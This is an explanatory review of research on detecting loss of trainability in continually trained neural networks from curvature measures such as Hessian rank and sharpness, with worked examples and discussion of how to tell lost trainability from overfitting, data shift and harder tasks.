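# Detecting loss of trainability from curvature before accuracy drops

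## What loss of trainability is, and what curvature measures

A neural network loses trainability when it becomes less able to reduce its error on new training data, even though a newly initialised network of the same design could still do so. This happens in networks trained for a long time, mostly on data that keep changing, and people usually notice it only after accuracy has dropped. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the error changes as the network's weights change. Statistics of curvature, measured during training, might reveal the problem earlier.

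Curvature measurements can give some warning of lost trainability. In small networks, curvature changes along with the failure, and several groups report that it changes first, but it is much less certain whether it predicts the failure reliably. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) saved copies of networks during training and tested which measurements could identify the more trainable copy in a pair. The Hessian rank, a count of curved directions, identified it in 72% to 82% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A measurement based on the gradient and the new data's labels identified it in 90% to 99%.

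### How training works and how it fails

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the training loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training data. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate, or step size, controls how far they move. A gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, so each step normally uses a small random sample, called a mini-batch, which makes the gradient somewhat noisy. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Some optimisers, such as Adam, also rescale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

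In continual learning, the data change over time and the network keeps training from its current weights, whereas usually the data stay the same throughout training and the weights are frozen afterwards. A task is a stretch of training on one fixed data distribution, and a task boundary is the point where the distribution changes. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) give every task the same number of updates, design the tasks to be equally hard, and record the error at the end of each one. If this error rises from task to task, the network is losing its ability to learn.

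A network that has lost trainability cannot learn new tasks, whereas a network with catastrophic forgetting learns them but then does badly on old ones. A network can forget an old task and still learn the next one as fast as a fresh network would. Researchers also study early warnings of forgetting. For example, *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) tests a signal for predicting the damage a new task does to performance on an earlier one.

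Loss of trainability is hard to distinguish from poor generalisation because researchers often call both "loss of plasticity", a broader term for any decline in the ability to learn from new data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) divides loss of plasticity into an inability to minimise the training objective, which is loss of trainability, and an inability to generalise to unseen inputs. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that a network cannot learn at all if updates no longer work, but that working updates can still produce a network that does badly on new examples. A fall in test accuracy therefore does not establish loss of trainability, since overfitting and data shift can also cause it.

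Wang and colleagues measure trainability by the k-step gain, the fraction of the loss on a given task that k further training steps remove.

k-step gain = (loss now − expected loss after k steps) / loss now

Dividing the drop in loss by the current loss makes networks at different stages comparable. A drop from 2.0 to 1.0 and a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 both give a gain of 0.5, although the second drop is only a tenth as large. The gain also depends on the task, so a low value may only mean that the task is hard.

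Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define plasticity loss by comparison with a fresh network. They train a copy of the network on randomly generated targets for a fixed budget (two thousand steps in their experiments) and record the final loss. They then do the same from the network's original random weights, and the difference between the two losses is the plasticity lost. A newly initialised network trained on the same task with the same budget serves as a control, but it is an imperfect upper bound. Wang and colleagues found that the gain rose quickly above its value at random initialisation before declining, perhaps because early tasks teach something useful for later ones.

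### The Continual ImageNet result

The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of two-way classification tasks, such as cats against houses, then stop signs against school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 separate test images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The network made 250 passes through the training images in mini-batches of 100, or 3,000 updates per task. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except that the researchers reset the weights feeding the two output units to zero at each boundary.

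Each pair of classes is about as hard as any other, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have kept its accuracy. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they had lost much of that accuracy at every learning rate tested, and scored either below or only slightly above a linear network, which has no hidden layers for learning features. These accuracies are averages over 30 runs. The study's 2023 preprint, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reported a drop from 89% on an early task to 77%.

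In a well-tuned network, performance first improved and then fell, and the researchers saw that pattern across many architectures, optimisers and settings. They also tested a problem that grew harder, adding five classes at a time from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images, until the network had to tell 100 apart. Accuracy would drop as classes were added even in a healthy network, so they compared the continually trained network with networks retrained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and finished 5% lower.

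Both experiments test on held-out images, so they demonstrate loss of plasticity in the broad sense. The test scores alone cannot show how much of the decline is due to lost trainability.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) later studied the question in language models, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained GPT-style models of 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding embedding tables) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of text per visit. After each full cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and tracked how quickly its validation loss fell. Every model eventually learned Vietnamese less efficiently than before. The 5-million and 12-million models began to deteriorate right after the first cycle and the 83-million model only after the seventh, but the delay before deterioration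 grew more slowly than model size. The effect also appeared in ordinary multilingual training with no task boundaries. They measured several suspected causes and found none that would definitively diagnose the problem. These models are tiny by current standards, but far larger than the networks used in nearly all the curvature evidence.

### The test beds

Most of that evidence comes from four artificial problems. They need little enough compute to run for hundreds of tasks, and in each one the experimenter controls exactly what changes.

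Random-label MNIST uses the 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits in MNIST. At every task boundary the experimenter gives the images new random labels, so the network can only memorise them. Accuracy on the training images therefore measures trainability directly, which makes this the cleanest of the four benchmarks for studying loss of trainability. Lewandowski and colleagues use 51,200 images and 40,000 updates per task. Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, use 21,000 images, 250 epochs per task and a stream of 40 tasks. In a similar set-up, Lyle and colleagues found that a network trained with Adam's default settings collapsed within a few label changes, on a task that a fresh network could solve perfectly.

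Each Permuted MNIST task scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way and keeps the true labels. A network without convolutional layers has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so every scrambling is equally hard. Dohare and colleagues ran 800 tasks, showing the network each of the 60,000 images once per task, one at a time. They gave no signal when the task changed and scored the network's answers during training. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 images per task and a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. Lewandowski and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on each scrambling. Results on Permuted MNIST are therefore not always comparable.

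Continual ImageNet is the problem described above. Lewandowski and colleagues run a shorter version with 500 tasks in which no class appears twice.

In Slowly-Changing Regression, the learner predicts a number instead of a category. The input is a string of bits, some random for every example and others fixed for long stretches. The task changes when one of the fixed bits flips. A frozen random network generates the correct answers. In Dohare and colleagues' version, this network has 100 hidden units and the learner has five, so the learner can never match it exactly and must keep tracking the best approximation. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 tasks of 1,000 examples and a learner with two hidden layers of five units. This learner is small enough for them to compute the curvature exactly, whereas researchers have to estimate it in larger networks.

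### A bowl with two weights

Suppose a network had only two weights, a and b, and its training loss were

L = ½ (10a² + 0.01b²)

The surface is a bowl with its lowest point at a = 0, b = 0. It is steep along a, where the gradient is 10a, and nearly flat along b, where the gradient is 0.01b.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, so its entries measure how quickly each part of the gradient changes as each weight changes. For this bowl it has 10 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because changing a does not affect the slope along b. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction whose curvature can be considered on its own, and its eigenvalue is that curvature. Here the eigenvectors are the two axes, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.01. In a real network, each eigenvector mixes many weights and there are as many eigenvalues as weights. Some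 eigenvalues may be negative, which means the surface bends downwards in those directions.

Gradient descent starts at a = 1, b = 20 with a learning rate of 0.15. At that starting point, the steep direction contributes 5 to the loss and the flat direction contributes 2.

| Steps taken | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 7.00 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 19.97 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 19.70 | 1.94 |
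| 100 | 0.000 | 17.21 | 1.48 |

Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom along each eigenvector by 1 − learning rate × eigenvalue. For a, the steep direction, that factor is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so each step takes a across the bottom to half its previous distance on the other side. For b it is 0.9985. After ten steps a has almost reached the bottom, while b needs about 460 steps to cover half its distance.

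A larger learning rate would speed up b, but too large a rate makes a, the steep direction, diverge. At 0.25, each step multiplies a by −1.5, so a goes from 1 to −1.5, 2.25, −3.4 and so on. Steps become unstable once the learning rate reaches 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is called the sharpness. The sharpness of this bowl is 10, so the limit is 0.2. The most curved direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. Baveja and colleagues use the same condition for real networks, adjusted for Adam's rescaling.

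Sharpness limits how large a step can be, while the Hessian rank concerns how many directions a step can make progress in. For a bowl-shaped loss whose Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, the rank is strictly 2, since neither eigenvalue is zero, but the direction with eigenvalue 0.01 is of little practical use. Researchers therefore count only the directions that account for nearly all the curvature. Lewandowski and colleagues add up the absolute values of the eigenvalues, largest first, and count how many it takes to exceed 99% of the total. In the bowl, the largest alone makes up 99.9%, so the rank is 1. Wang and colleagues square the eigenvalues before adding them, which gives the large ones more weight. With eigenvalues of 10 and 0.5, the plain sum gives a rank of 2 and the squared sum a rank of 1, so a reported Hessian rank is hard to interpret without its definition and threshold.

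Rank can fall while sharpness stays the same. If the eigenvalues went from 10 and 5 to 10 and 0.01, the sharpness would still be 10, but the rank would drop from 2 to 1. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) calls it spectral collapse when most eigenvalues shrink towards zero and leave only a few usable directions.

The bowl also shows that no curvature statistic is enough on its own to predict how much a network will learn. If training starts at a = 0, b = 20 instead, the Hessian, sharpness and rank are all the same. But all the remaining loss now lies in the flat direction, and ten steps remove 3% of it, compared with 72% from the earlier starting point. Learning depends on the network's position on the loss surface as well as the surface's shape, and the gradient provides information about that position that curvature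 does not.

The Hessian H approximates the loss surface only locally. For a small change δ in the weights, the new loss is roughly the old loss, plus the gradient times δ, plus ½ δᵀHδ. Further away, the curvature changes. It also changes when a new task begins, even if the weights stay the same, because the new data define a new loss surface. Weights that had settled at a minimum of the old surface are now on a slope of the new one, and the curvature there depends on where earlier training left them. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore measure the Hessian's rank on the new task's data at the start of the task. The worry is that, after many tasks, each new surface is flat in most directions, including those in which the weights need to move to reduce the error.

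### What an early warning has to do

A warning rule may use only information available at the step where it fires. This condition is easy to break, for example by choosing a threshold after seeing the accuracy curve or by smoothing with an average that includes later steps. It also affects the choice of indicator. A label-aware indicator needs the new task's labels, so it cannot be computed before the task boundary. In the random-label set-up of Lewandowski and colleagues, that leaves at most the 40,000 updates of the task in question for a warning. A label-agnostic indicator uses only inputs and weights, so it could fire earlier, but it contains no information about what the network must learn next.

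In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested whether a record of past training predicts future learning better than measurements of the current network do. They fixed their criteria before the main run and opened the reserved test measurements only once. In small networks, adding the history made predictions 21.4% worse, though with only six test histories the interval ran from 91.9% worse to 8.1% better. If this result holds up, an alarm for loss of trainability may need only a saved copy of the network, not a log of the whole run.

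The warning must also come before accuracy falls, and early enough to act on. Performance often rises before it declines, so a fall needs a fixed definition, such as dropping below the fresh-network control by a stated margin. Lead time can then be measured as the number of steps or tasks between warning and failure, though it can make a warning look better than it is. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) reports an example from a related problem, sudden spikes in the loss of a network with 241 weights. Sharpness crossed a theoretical threshold at about step 10, and the spikes followed 23 to 85 steps later. The crossing did come first, but every lead time is measured from that one crossing, and an alarm that turns on at step 10 and stays on would precede any later spike.

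An alarm must also stay quiet in healthy runs. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026), which also studies loss spikes, reports both detections and false alarms. Its rule caught 22 of 23 spikes in advance, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. A much simpler rule, based on how jagged the loss curve was, caught all 23 with the same false alarm rate. At that rate, a single random-label task of 40,000 updates would produce about ten false alarms, which would be tolerable if each one triggered a quick check but ruinous if each one reset the network. The simpler rule's result also matters because measuring curvature takes far more compute than reading the loss.

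### Together, before, or predictably

Papers on curvature and trainability make three claims of different strength, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that curvature changes together with the failure. Lewandowski and colleagues claim, for example, that loss of plasticity co-occurs with a drop in Hessian rank at the start of new tasks. Two curves that move together are enough to support this. The claim is useful for understanding the problem, but an indicator that moves at the same moment as accuracy gives no advance warning.

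A stronger claim is that curvature changes before the failure. Prakash and colleagues write that spectral collapse precedes the inability to learn, and Baveja and colleagues write the same of unstable sharpness. A quantity measured at the start of a task always comes before the score at the end of that task, so the order of events within one task proves little. An indicator is more informative if it deteriorates while the network is still doing well on its tasks. Even then, a quantity that drifts steadily in one direction can easily change before a failure, whether or not the two are related. For example, the size of the weights grows in many long runs, including runs that later fail, but Lewandowski and colleagues also saw it grow without apparent limit in a network that kept learning every task.

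An alarm for loss of trainability needs evidence that curvature changes predictably enough to forecast the failure. That evidence must come from runs that were not used to set the alarm's rule, and some of those runs must be healthy. Wang and colleagues come closest to providing it, since they score each indicator by how well it predicts later learning. But they test only whether an indicator can pick which of two saved networks will learn more. A rule that ranks pairs well doesn't provide a threshold for raising an alarm or show how far ahead of the failure the alarm would come.

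## Telling lost trainability from overfitting, data shift and harder tasks

To test an alarm for lost trainability, an experimenter needs runs in which the network lost trainability, and falling accuracy is not enough to identify them. Accuracy may also fall because the network is overfitting, meaning that it fits its training data well but does badly on other examples. The new task may be harder. The data may have only just changed, so that the network needs time to adapt. The optimiser may still be using averages from the old task. Each possibility has its own test, which compares two runs or two measurements that differ in one respect.

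### Training error against held-out error

The easiest test is to check the training error at the end of the task. If it is low, optimisation worked, and a fall in held-out accuracy is a failure to generalise. If it is high, optimisation fell short, but the cause may be the task rather than the network.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, gave the classic example of good optimisation with poor generalisation. They warm-started an 18-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, by training it on half of the CIFAR-10 image set for 350 epochs and then on the whole set for another 350. They trained a second ResNet on the whole set from random weights. Both reached the highest possible training accuracy, but the warm-started network did worse on test images. In a wider comparison, with a third of the data held out, the warm-started ResNet scored 74.4% on CIFAR-10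 and the fresh one 78.0%. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. On SVHN, an easier set of photographed house numbers, they were almost equal, at 93.5% and 93.6%.

A few epochs on the partial data were enough to cause the harm. When Ash and Adams supplied the images 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as more data arrived. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and a convex loss, was not significantly harmed.

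These networks had lost plasticity in the broad sense but kept their trainability, so someone who saw only the test scores might have concluded that they could no longer learn properly. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports the same pattern for modern networks that continue training from earlier weights. They generally keep their trainability, whereas small networks often lose it in prolonged training. Several methods made the training loss converge faster without improving accuracy on unseen data.

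Modern architectures can still lose trainability. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a ResNet of about 11 million weights on CIFAR-10 images, giving the images new random labels at every task boundary, and its training accuracy declined. Fitting a long series of contradictory labellings is much harder for a network than one warm start on a larger share of the same data.

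The gap between training and held-out accuracy is less useful alone. Healthy networks have a gap too, so *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* tracks how much it widens over time. Even the widening can mislead, because a network that cannot fit its training data tends to have a small gap. If training accuracy falls from 99% to 60% and held-out accuracy from 85% to 58%, the gap shrinks from 14 points to 2 while the network gets much worse. The training error therefore has to be checked first.

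### Random labels

Random labels take generalisation out of the picture, because no network can do better than chance on held-out images that have them.

In Liu and Mou's random-label version with MNIST digits, a network with four layers of 256 units fell from 100% training accuracy to random guessing within 50 tasks. When they instead kept the true labels and shuffled the pixels of handwritten characters at each task boundary, the same kind of network's test accuracy dropped by only around 10% over 100 tasks, probably because it could reuse features it had already learned. Random labels give the clearest measurement, but a network would probably fail more slowly on data with some continuity.

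A high training error on random labels can also mean that the network was always too weak to fit them. Lewandowski and colleagues tested a network with only linear layers, which could represent only straight-line relationships between pixels and outputs. Its error stayed low on every task when there were 1,280 images, but with the full set of 51,200 it was high from the start and stayed constant. The network had not lost trainability, because it did no worse on late tasks than on early ones.

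### A fresh network on the same task

Outside such artificial problems, tasks are seldom equally hard, so the experimenter needs a fresh network as a control. Let C₁ and Cₖ be the training losses of the continually trained network at the end of task 1 and task k, and let F₁ and Fₖ be the losses of a fresh network on the same two tasks. On task 1, the continually trained network is itself fresh, so C₁ = F₁. It follows that

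Cₖ − C₁ = (Fₖ − F₁) + (Cₖ − Fₖ)

Part of the rise in loss would also occur in a fresh network, and the rest comes from the original network's earlier training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss rises from 0.10 on task 1 to 0.45 on task 30, and that a fresh network reaches 0.30 on task 30. Then 0.20 of the rise reflects the harder task and 0.15 reflects the earlier training. Without the fresh network for comparison, all 0.35 would look like damage from earlier training.

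Incremental CIFAR, which adds five classes of CIFAR-100 at a time, is the standard example of tasks that get harder. Random guessing would score 20% on the first task and 1% on the last. Prakash and colleagues therefore added a baseline that restarts from random weights at every task change, and counted a method as preserving plasticity only if it beat that baseline. Ordinary training failed this test, as did continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitialising little-used units, and spectral regularisation, which restrains the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The last two methods had preserved plasticity on Continual ImageNet.

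A continually trained network could lose much of its ability to learn and still beat the reinitialised baseline on this problem, because the tasks overlap. By the last task, it has already trained on 95 of the 100 classes, while the baseline has trained on none of them. Losing to the baseline is strong evidence of harm, but accuracy on unseen images does not show whether the harm is to trainability or to generalisation.

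The training budget also affects the result, so a fair control needs the budget that the network will have in use. Lyle and colleagues saved copies of a network at different points in training and gave each one new targets to fit. Later copies learned more slowly but did not get stuck at a higher loss. With an unlimited budget, the old and fresh networks might reach the same loss, and the comparison would miss the slowdown. Lewandowski and colleagues varied the budget from 25 to 400 epochs per task on random labels, and the networks lost plasticity at both extremes. More epochs delayed the loss of plasticity only slightly, but lowered the error at which the networks levelled off.

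Each control requires a full extra training run on the task, so running one for every task roughly doubles the computation. Short training probes, which measure the k-step gain, can substitute for these controls and need less computation.

### Stale optimiser averages

The optimiser can impair training even when the network's weights are still trainable. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. Each step equals the learning rate times the average gradient, divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. By default, the average gradient keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the average squared gradient keeps 99.9%, so the second average adapts far more slowly.

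For example, suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 0.001 near the end of a memorised task, so Adam moves the weight by one learning rate per step. Then the labels change, and the gradient jumps to 1 and stays there. After one step, the average gradient is about 0.101 and the average squared gradient is about 0.001, whose square root is 0.032, so the step is 3.2 times the learning rate. The step grows to about 6.6 times the learning rate after 12 steps and is still more than three times the learning rate after 100. Every weight whose gradient jumped this way takes oversized steps at the same time.

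Steps like these caused the collapse in Lyle and colleagues' random-label experiment, which trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 5,000 MNIST images. Most hidden units ended up outputting zero for every image. Lyle and colleagues fixed this by making the average of squared gradients adapt as fast as the average gradient, with each keeping 90% of its previous value at every step, and by adding 0.001 under the square root. When both averages decay at the same rate, the step can never exceed the learning rate, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

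To test for stale averages, the experimenter copies the network at the task boundary and trains both copies on the new task, one with the old averages and one with the averages cleared. If the cleared copy keeps up with a fresh network and the other does not, the optimiser's state was the problem. The reset has to include Adam's step counter, which determines how much Adam enlarges its averages early in training to make up for their starting at zero. If the averages return to zero but the counter stays at 40,000, the correction is missing and the first step is again about 3.2 times the learning rate, which is the fault the test is meant to detect.

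Stale optimiser averages explain only part of the loss of trainability. In separate experiments modelled on reinforcement learning, Lyle and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser alone did not improve plasticity. In their language-model study, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cleared the optimiser and repeated the learning-rate warm-up at the start of each task, but their models still deteriorated. The remaining problem in those runs was in the weights. Clearing the averages at one task boundary does not test for a slow drift in the effective step size over many tasks, which is a different problem.

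### The same weights on old and new data

A task boundary also complicates curvature measurements, since the Hessian can jump there although no weight has moved.

A data shift can lower the Hessian's rank without any change in the weights. Suppose a model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a and b are its weights, and its loss is half the average squared error. Its Hessian depends only on the inputs, and the diagonal entries are the averages of x₁² and x₂². If the old task has two examples, with inputs (4, 0) and (0, 2), the eigenvalues are 8 and 2. Both are needed to cover 99% of the total curvature, so the rank is 2. In the new task, the second example becomes (0, 0.2). The eigenvalues are now 8 and 0.02, and the larger one covers 99.8% of the curvature, so the rank is 1. Someone who recorded only the rank before and after the task boundary might wrongly attribute the drop to the network.

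Measuring the same weights on both datasets isolates this effect. It takes three measurements:

- the Hessian on the old task's data when the old task began;
- the Hessian on the old task's data when it ended;
- the Hessian on the new task's data, before any training on it.

The data are fixed during the old task, so any change in the spectrum between its start and end comes from the movement of the weights. At the boundary only the data change, so they cause the jump. Each comparison should use the same number of examples, because the spectrum depends on sample size.

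Prakash and colleagues write the Hessian as the sum of two matrices. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix describes how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights, scaled by the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The remainder multiplies the prediction errors by the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. With the usual classification loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix depends on the predictions but not on the correct labels. If only the labels change, this matrix is the same on both sides of the boundary, and the whole jump in curvature comes from the remainder. The remainder is close to zero while the predictions match the labels and can become large once they do not. A curvature estimate that keeps only the Gauss-Newton matrix would therefore show no jump at a random-label boundary.

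The comparison at one boundary does not show whether the network is deteriorating over many tasks. Between the start of task 10 and the start of task 40, both the weights and the data have changed. One solution is to also measure a fresh network on each new task, which shows the curvature that the data alone would produce. Theory suggests that this baseline should stay flat for Permuted MNIST. Prakash and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of an infinitely wide network, scrambling the pixels does not change the matrix that governs how fast the network learns. If real networks of ordinary width show fewer and fewer curved directions across scramblings, the cause is the earlier training.

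Another solution is to measure curvature on the same task each time. Lyle and colleagues computed the Hessian of an artificial loss whose target was the network's current output plus random noise, so the measurement did not depend on the task the network was learning. They also compared two networks that started from the same weights and took steps of equal length, one following the gradient on changing targets and the other moving in random directions. Curvature in the steepest directions grew in both, but much faster in the network that followed the gradient. This control separates the effect of training from the effect of moving away from a well-chosen starting point.

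### Error at the end of a task and average error during it

A network can appear to be failing when error is averaged over each task but not when it is recorded at the end. Lewandowski and colleagues show a case with regularisation in which the error at the end of each task stayed constant, but the average error rose from task to task because each task began with a higher error.

A network with random weights spreads its guesses over the ten digits, which gives a classification loss of about 2.3. A network that has just memorised other labels starts with a higher loss because it makes confident predictions, most of them now wrong, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss starts at 2.3 on the first task and at 6 on the thirtieth, and that on both tasks it decays towards 0.1 with a time constant of a tenth of the task. The average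 loss more than doubles, from 0.32 on the first task to 0.69 on the thirtieth, even though the time constant and the final loss are the same.

The end-of-task error can miss a loss of trainability, because a network given enough steps can take four times as long to learn and still finish with the same error. The slower learning that Lyle and colleagues saw would not change the final error until the network ran out of steps. It is best to record the starting loss, the final loss and the time taken to get most of the way from one to the other. If only the starting loss is rising, the data shift is the likely cause. If the time is lengthening, the network is losing trainability, even if its final error still looks good.

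### Language models: a small effect on a mixed measure

The distinction between average and final error also matters for the language-model study by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. Their score is the area under the validation-loss curve as a copy of the model trains on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, the language left out of the rotation, so it is an average over the whole learning period. They report it as a percentage change from the same model's score after its first cycle of languages:

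change = 100 × (area after cycle k / area after cycle 1 − 1)

The two smallest models worsened from the start, but larger ones improved first. The 53-million model's area fell by 0.5% and the 314-million model's by more than 1.5% before the trend reversed. To locate the reversal, the researchers tested more often and smoothed each curve over three measurements. Models also scored consistently better on Vietnamese just after English and worse just after Japanese, and these differences often hid the small effect the researchers were looking for. They therefore tested only after languages that helped about equally with Vietnamese.

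The turning points followed a power law, T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83, where P is the number of weights outside the embedding tables and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before deterioration. Doubling P multiplies T by about 1.8. For a model with one billion weights, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is consistent with a 2025 report by Springer and colleagues that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. However, the models with 12 million and 53 million weights are visible outliers from the fit, and one billion weights is about three times the size of the largest model that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested.

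Models of 5, 12 and 27 million weights deteriorated even without task boundaries, when they trained on all eight languages mixed together. After 475 billion tokens, the 27-million-weight model performed worse than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages one at a time. Shifting data therefore seems to speed up the deterioration without being necessary for it.

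It is less clear whether this is lost trainability, because validation loss depends on both the ability to fit new data and the ability to generalise from them. Differences in generalisation probably have only a small effect on it here. Each copy trains for 9,537 steps of about half a million tokens, or roughly one pass through its 5 billion tokens, and a model that sees each passage once has little opportunity to memorise. Training loss and validation loss should therefore stay close, but a reported training loss would show whether they do.

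A larger doubt is that the study compares each model with its own earlier state, not with a fresh network. After dozens of cycles, a model could be slightly worse at learning Vietnamese than it was after one and still be far better than an untrained model. The area also includes the starting loss, so a model that begins Vietnamese with a higher loss will score worse even if it then learns at the same speed. The study shows that language models become less efficient at learning a new language, but it does not establish that they meet the stricter definition of lost trainability.

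The internal measurements did not settle the question either. In the 53-million model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. The 12-million model deteriorated most, yet its share of inactive units did not rise from the fifth cycle onwards. In the 106-million model, average weight size fell steadily between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its learning was getting worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not report curvature for these models.

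### Gradual change

Most test beds change the task in a single step, and Liu and Mou asked how much of the damage comes from that. For random labels, they gradually changed the old labels to an even spread over all the classes, and then to the new labels. A step size sets the speed, from 1 for a sudden switch down to 0.02 for a very gradual one.

On random-label MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks with sudden switches. Blending the old labels into the new ones in steps of 0.5 helped somewhat, and steps of 0.02 kept accuracy almost perfect throughout. On a synthetic text task, where a small language model had to learn a new cipher each time, accuracy dropped after 12 tasks with sudden switches but not with gradual ones, which changed the proportions of old and new examples instead of blending labels.

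Abruptness is therefore a cause of lost trainability in these networks, beyond the temporary fall in accuracy that follows any switch. When data drift slowly, failures should come later than the standard test beds suggest. However, the benefit of label blending may come partly from erasing what the network learned. Halfway through each transition, every image has the same uninformative target, and training towards it wipes out the network's confident predictions before the new labels arrive. Erasure cannot be the whole explanation, because mixing old and new examples involves no such midpoint and worked as well on text.

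Liu and Mou also report that gradual change kept the largest eigenvalue low. This would connect their result to sharpness if they meant the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, but they attribute it to the Hessian in one place and to the weight matrices in another. The result is therefore weak evidence about curvature.

### Reinforcement learning with noise

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and its data change whenever its behaviour does. The controls above are harder to run here because there is often no held-out set and a fresh agent would collect different data. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tried to separate lost plasticity from a harder problem. They trained agents for a million steps on three simulated movement tasks (a walking humanoid, a running quadruped and a simpler two-legged runner)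 and added random noise to the agents' observations or actions.

Noise makes any task harder, so falling rewards alone would not show that a network had lost trainability. Bordne and Biedenkapp rescaled the rewards for each task and noise level so that a random agent scored zero and the best configuration scored one. They also measured plasticity directly, as the k-step gain on an artificial task whose targets were the network's own predictions plus a random offset for each input. These targets kept the starting loss about the same for every network, so that one with unusually large or varied outputs would not begin at a disadvantage.

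The results differed across the three movement tasks. On the quadruped, most agents that did no better than random had lost plasticity catastrophically, and more noise made such losses more common. On the humanoid, agents with only mild plasticity loss often failed under heavy noise, and some failed without any noise. On the simplest task, noisy agents kept more plasticity on average, and those with more plasticity tended to score slightly lower.

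In the hardest quadruped runs, the main failure was different. The part of the agent that predicts future rewards began to produce values that were far too high, and training never recovered. Periodic resets helped most under observation noise, and their advantage grew with the noise. But each reset both reinitialised the networks and cleared Adam's averages, so either change could have caused the improvement. Telling which one did would require an experiment that resets only one of them.

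### Four cases side by side

The numbers in the table are invented. In all four cases, the network reached 99% training accuracy and 90% held-out accuracy on early tasks, but its held-out accuracy has now fallen to 70%. The remaining columns give accuracy at the end of the current task for the continually trained network and for a fresh network with the same budget.

| Case | Held-out accuracy when noticed | Training, continual | Training, fresh | Held-out, continual | Held-out, fresh |
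|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trainability | 70% | 76% | 99% | 73% | 90% |
| Overfitting | 70% | 99% | 99% | 73% | 90% |
| Harder task | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% | 73% |
| Passing shift | 70% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

The continually trained network ends at 73% held-out accuracy whether it has lost trainability, overfitted or met a harder task, so this measure can't distinguish the three. Training accuracy identifies overfitting, because the network has fitted its data almost perfectly. Comparison with the fresh network separates the other two cases. When trainability is lost, the fresh network reaches 99% and the old one 76%, but when the task is harder, the fresh network does no better than the old one. A temporary data shift can be identified by waiting, because accuracy returns to 90% by the end of the task.

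The fresh network's held-out accuracy also helps identify overfitting. Here it is 90%, against 73% for the old network, so the old network generalises badly because of its history, as in Ash and Adams' experiments. If the fresh network had also scored 73%, the task would have too few examples to learn from. If the diagnosis were lost trainability, one would still need to repeat the run with Adam's running averages cleared before blaming the weights. Real differences are rarely this large. Ash and Adams found gaps of a few percentage points, so the comparison should include fresh networks from several random initialisations.

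### When several causes act together

The tests work well when only one thing has gone wrong. Baveja and colleagues point out that several mechanisms can contribute to lost trainability, depending on how the learning algorithm is set up, and some combinations remain hard to separate.

The effects of task difficulty and lost trainability on loss are not additive. Suppose an old network learns at half the speed of a fresh one and both train for 3,000 steps. If a fresh network can learn a task in 1,000 steps, the old one needs 2,000, so both learn it in the time available. If a fresh network needs all 3,000 steps, the old one gets only halfway. The old network has lost the same amount of trainability in both cases, but comparing it with a fresh one shows no gap in loss on the easy task and a large gap on the hard one. The rise in loss can still be split into a part due to task difficulty and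 a part due to the network's history, but the size of the second part depends on the task used to measure it.

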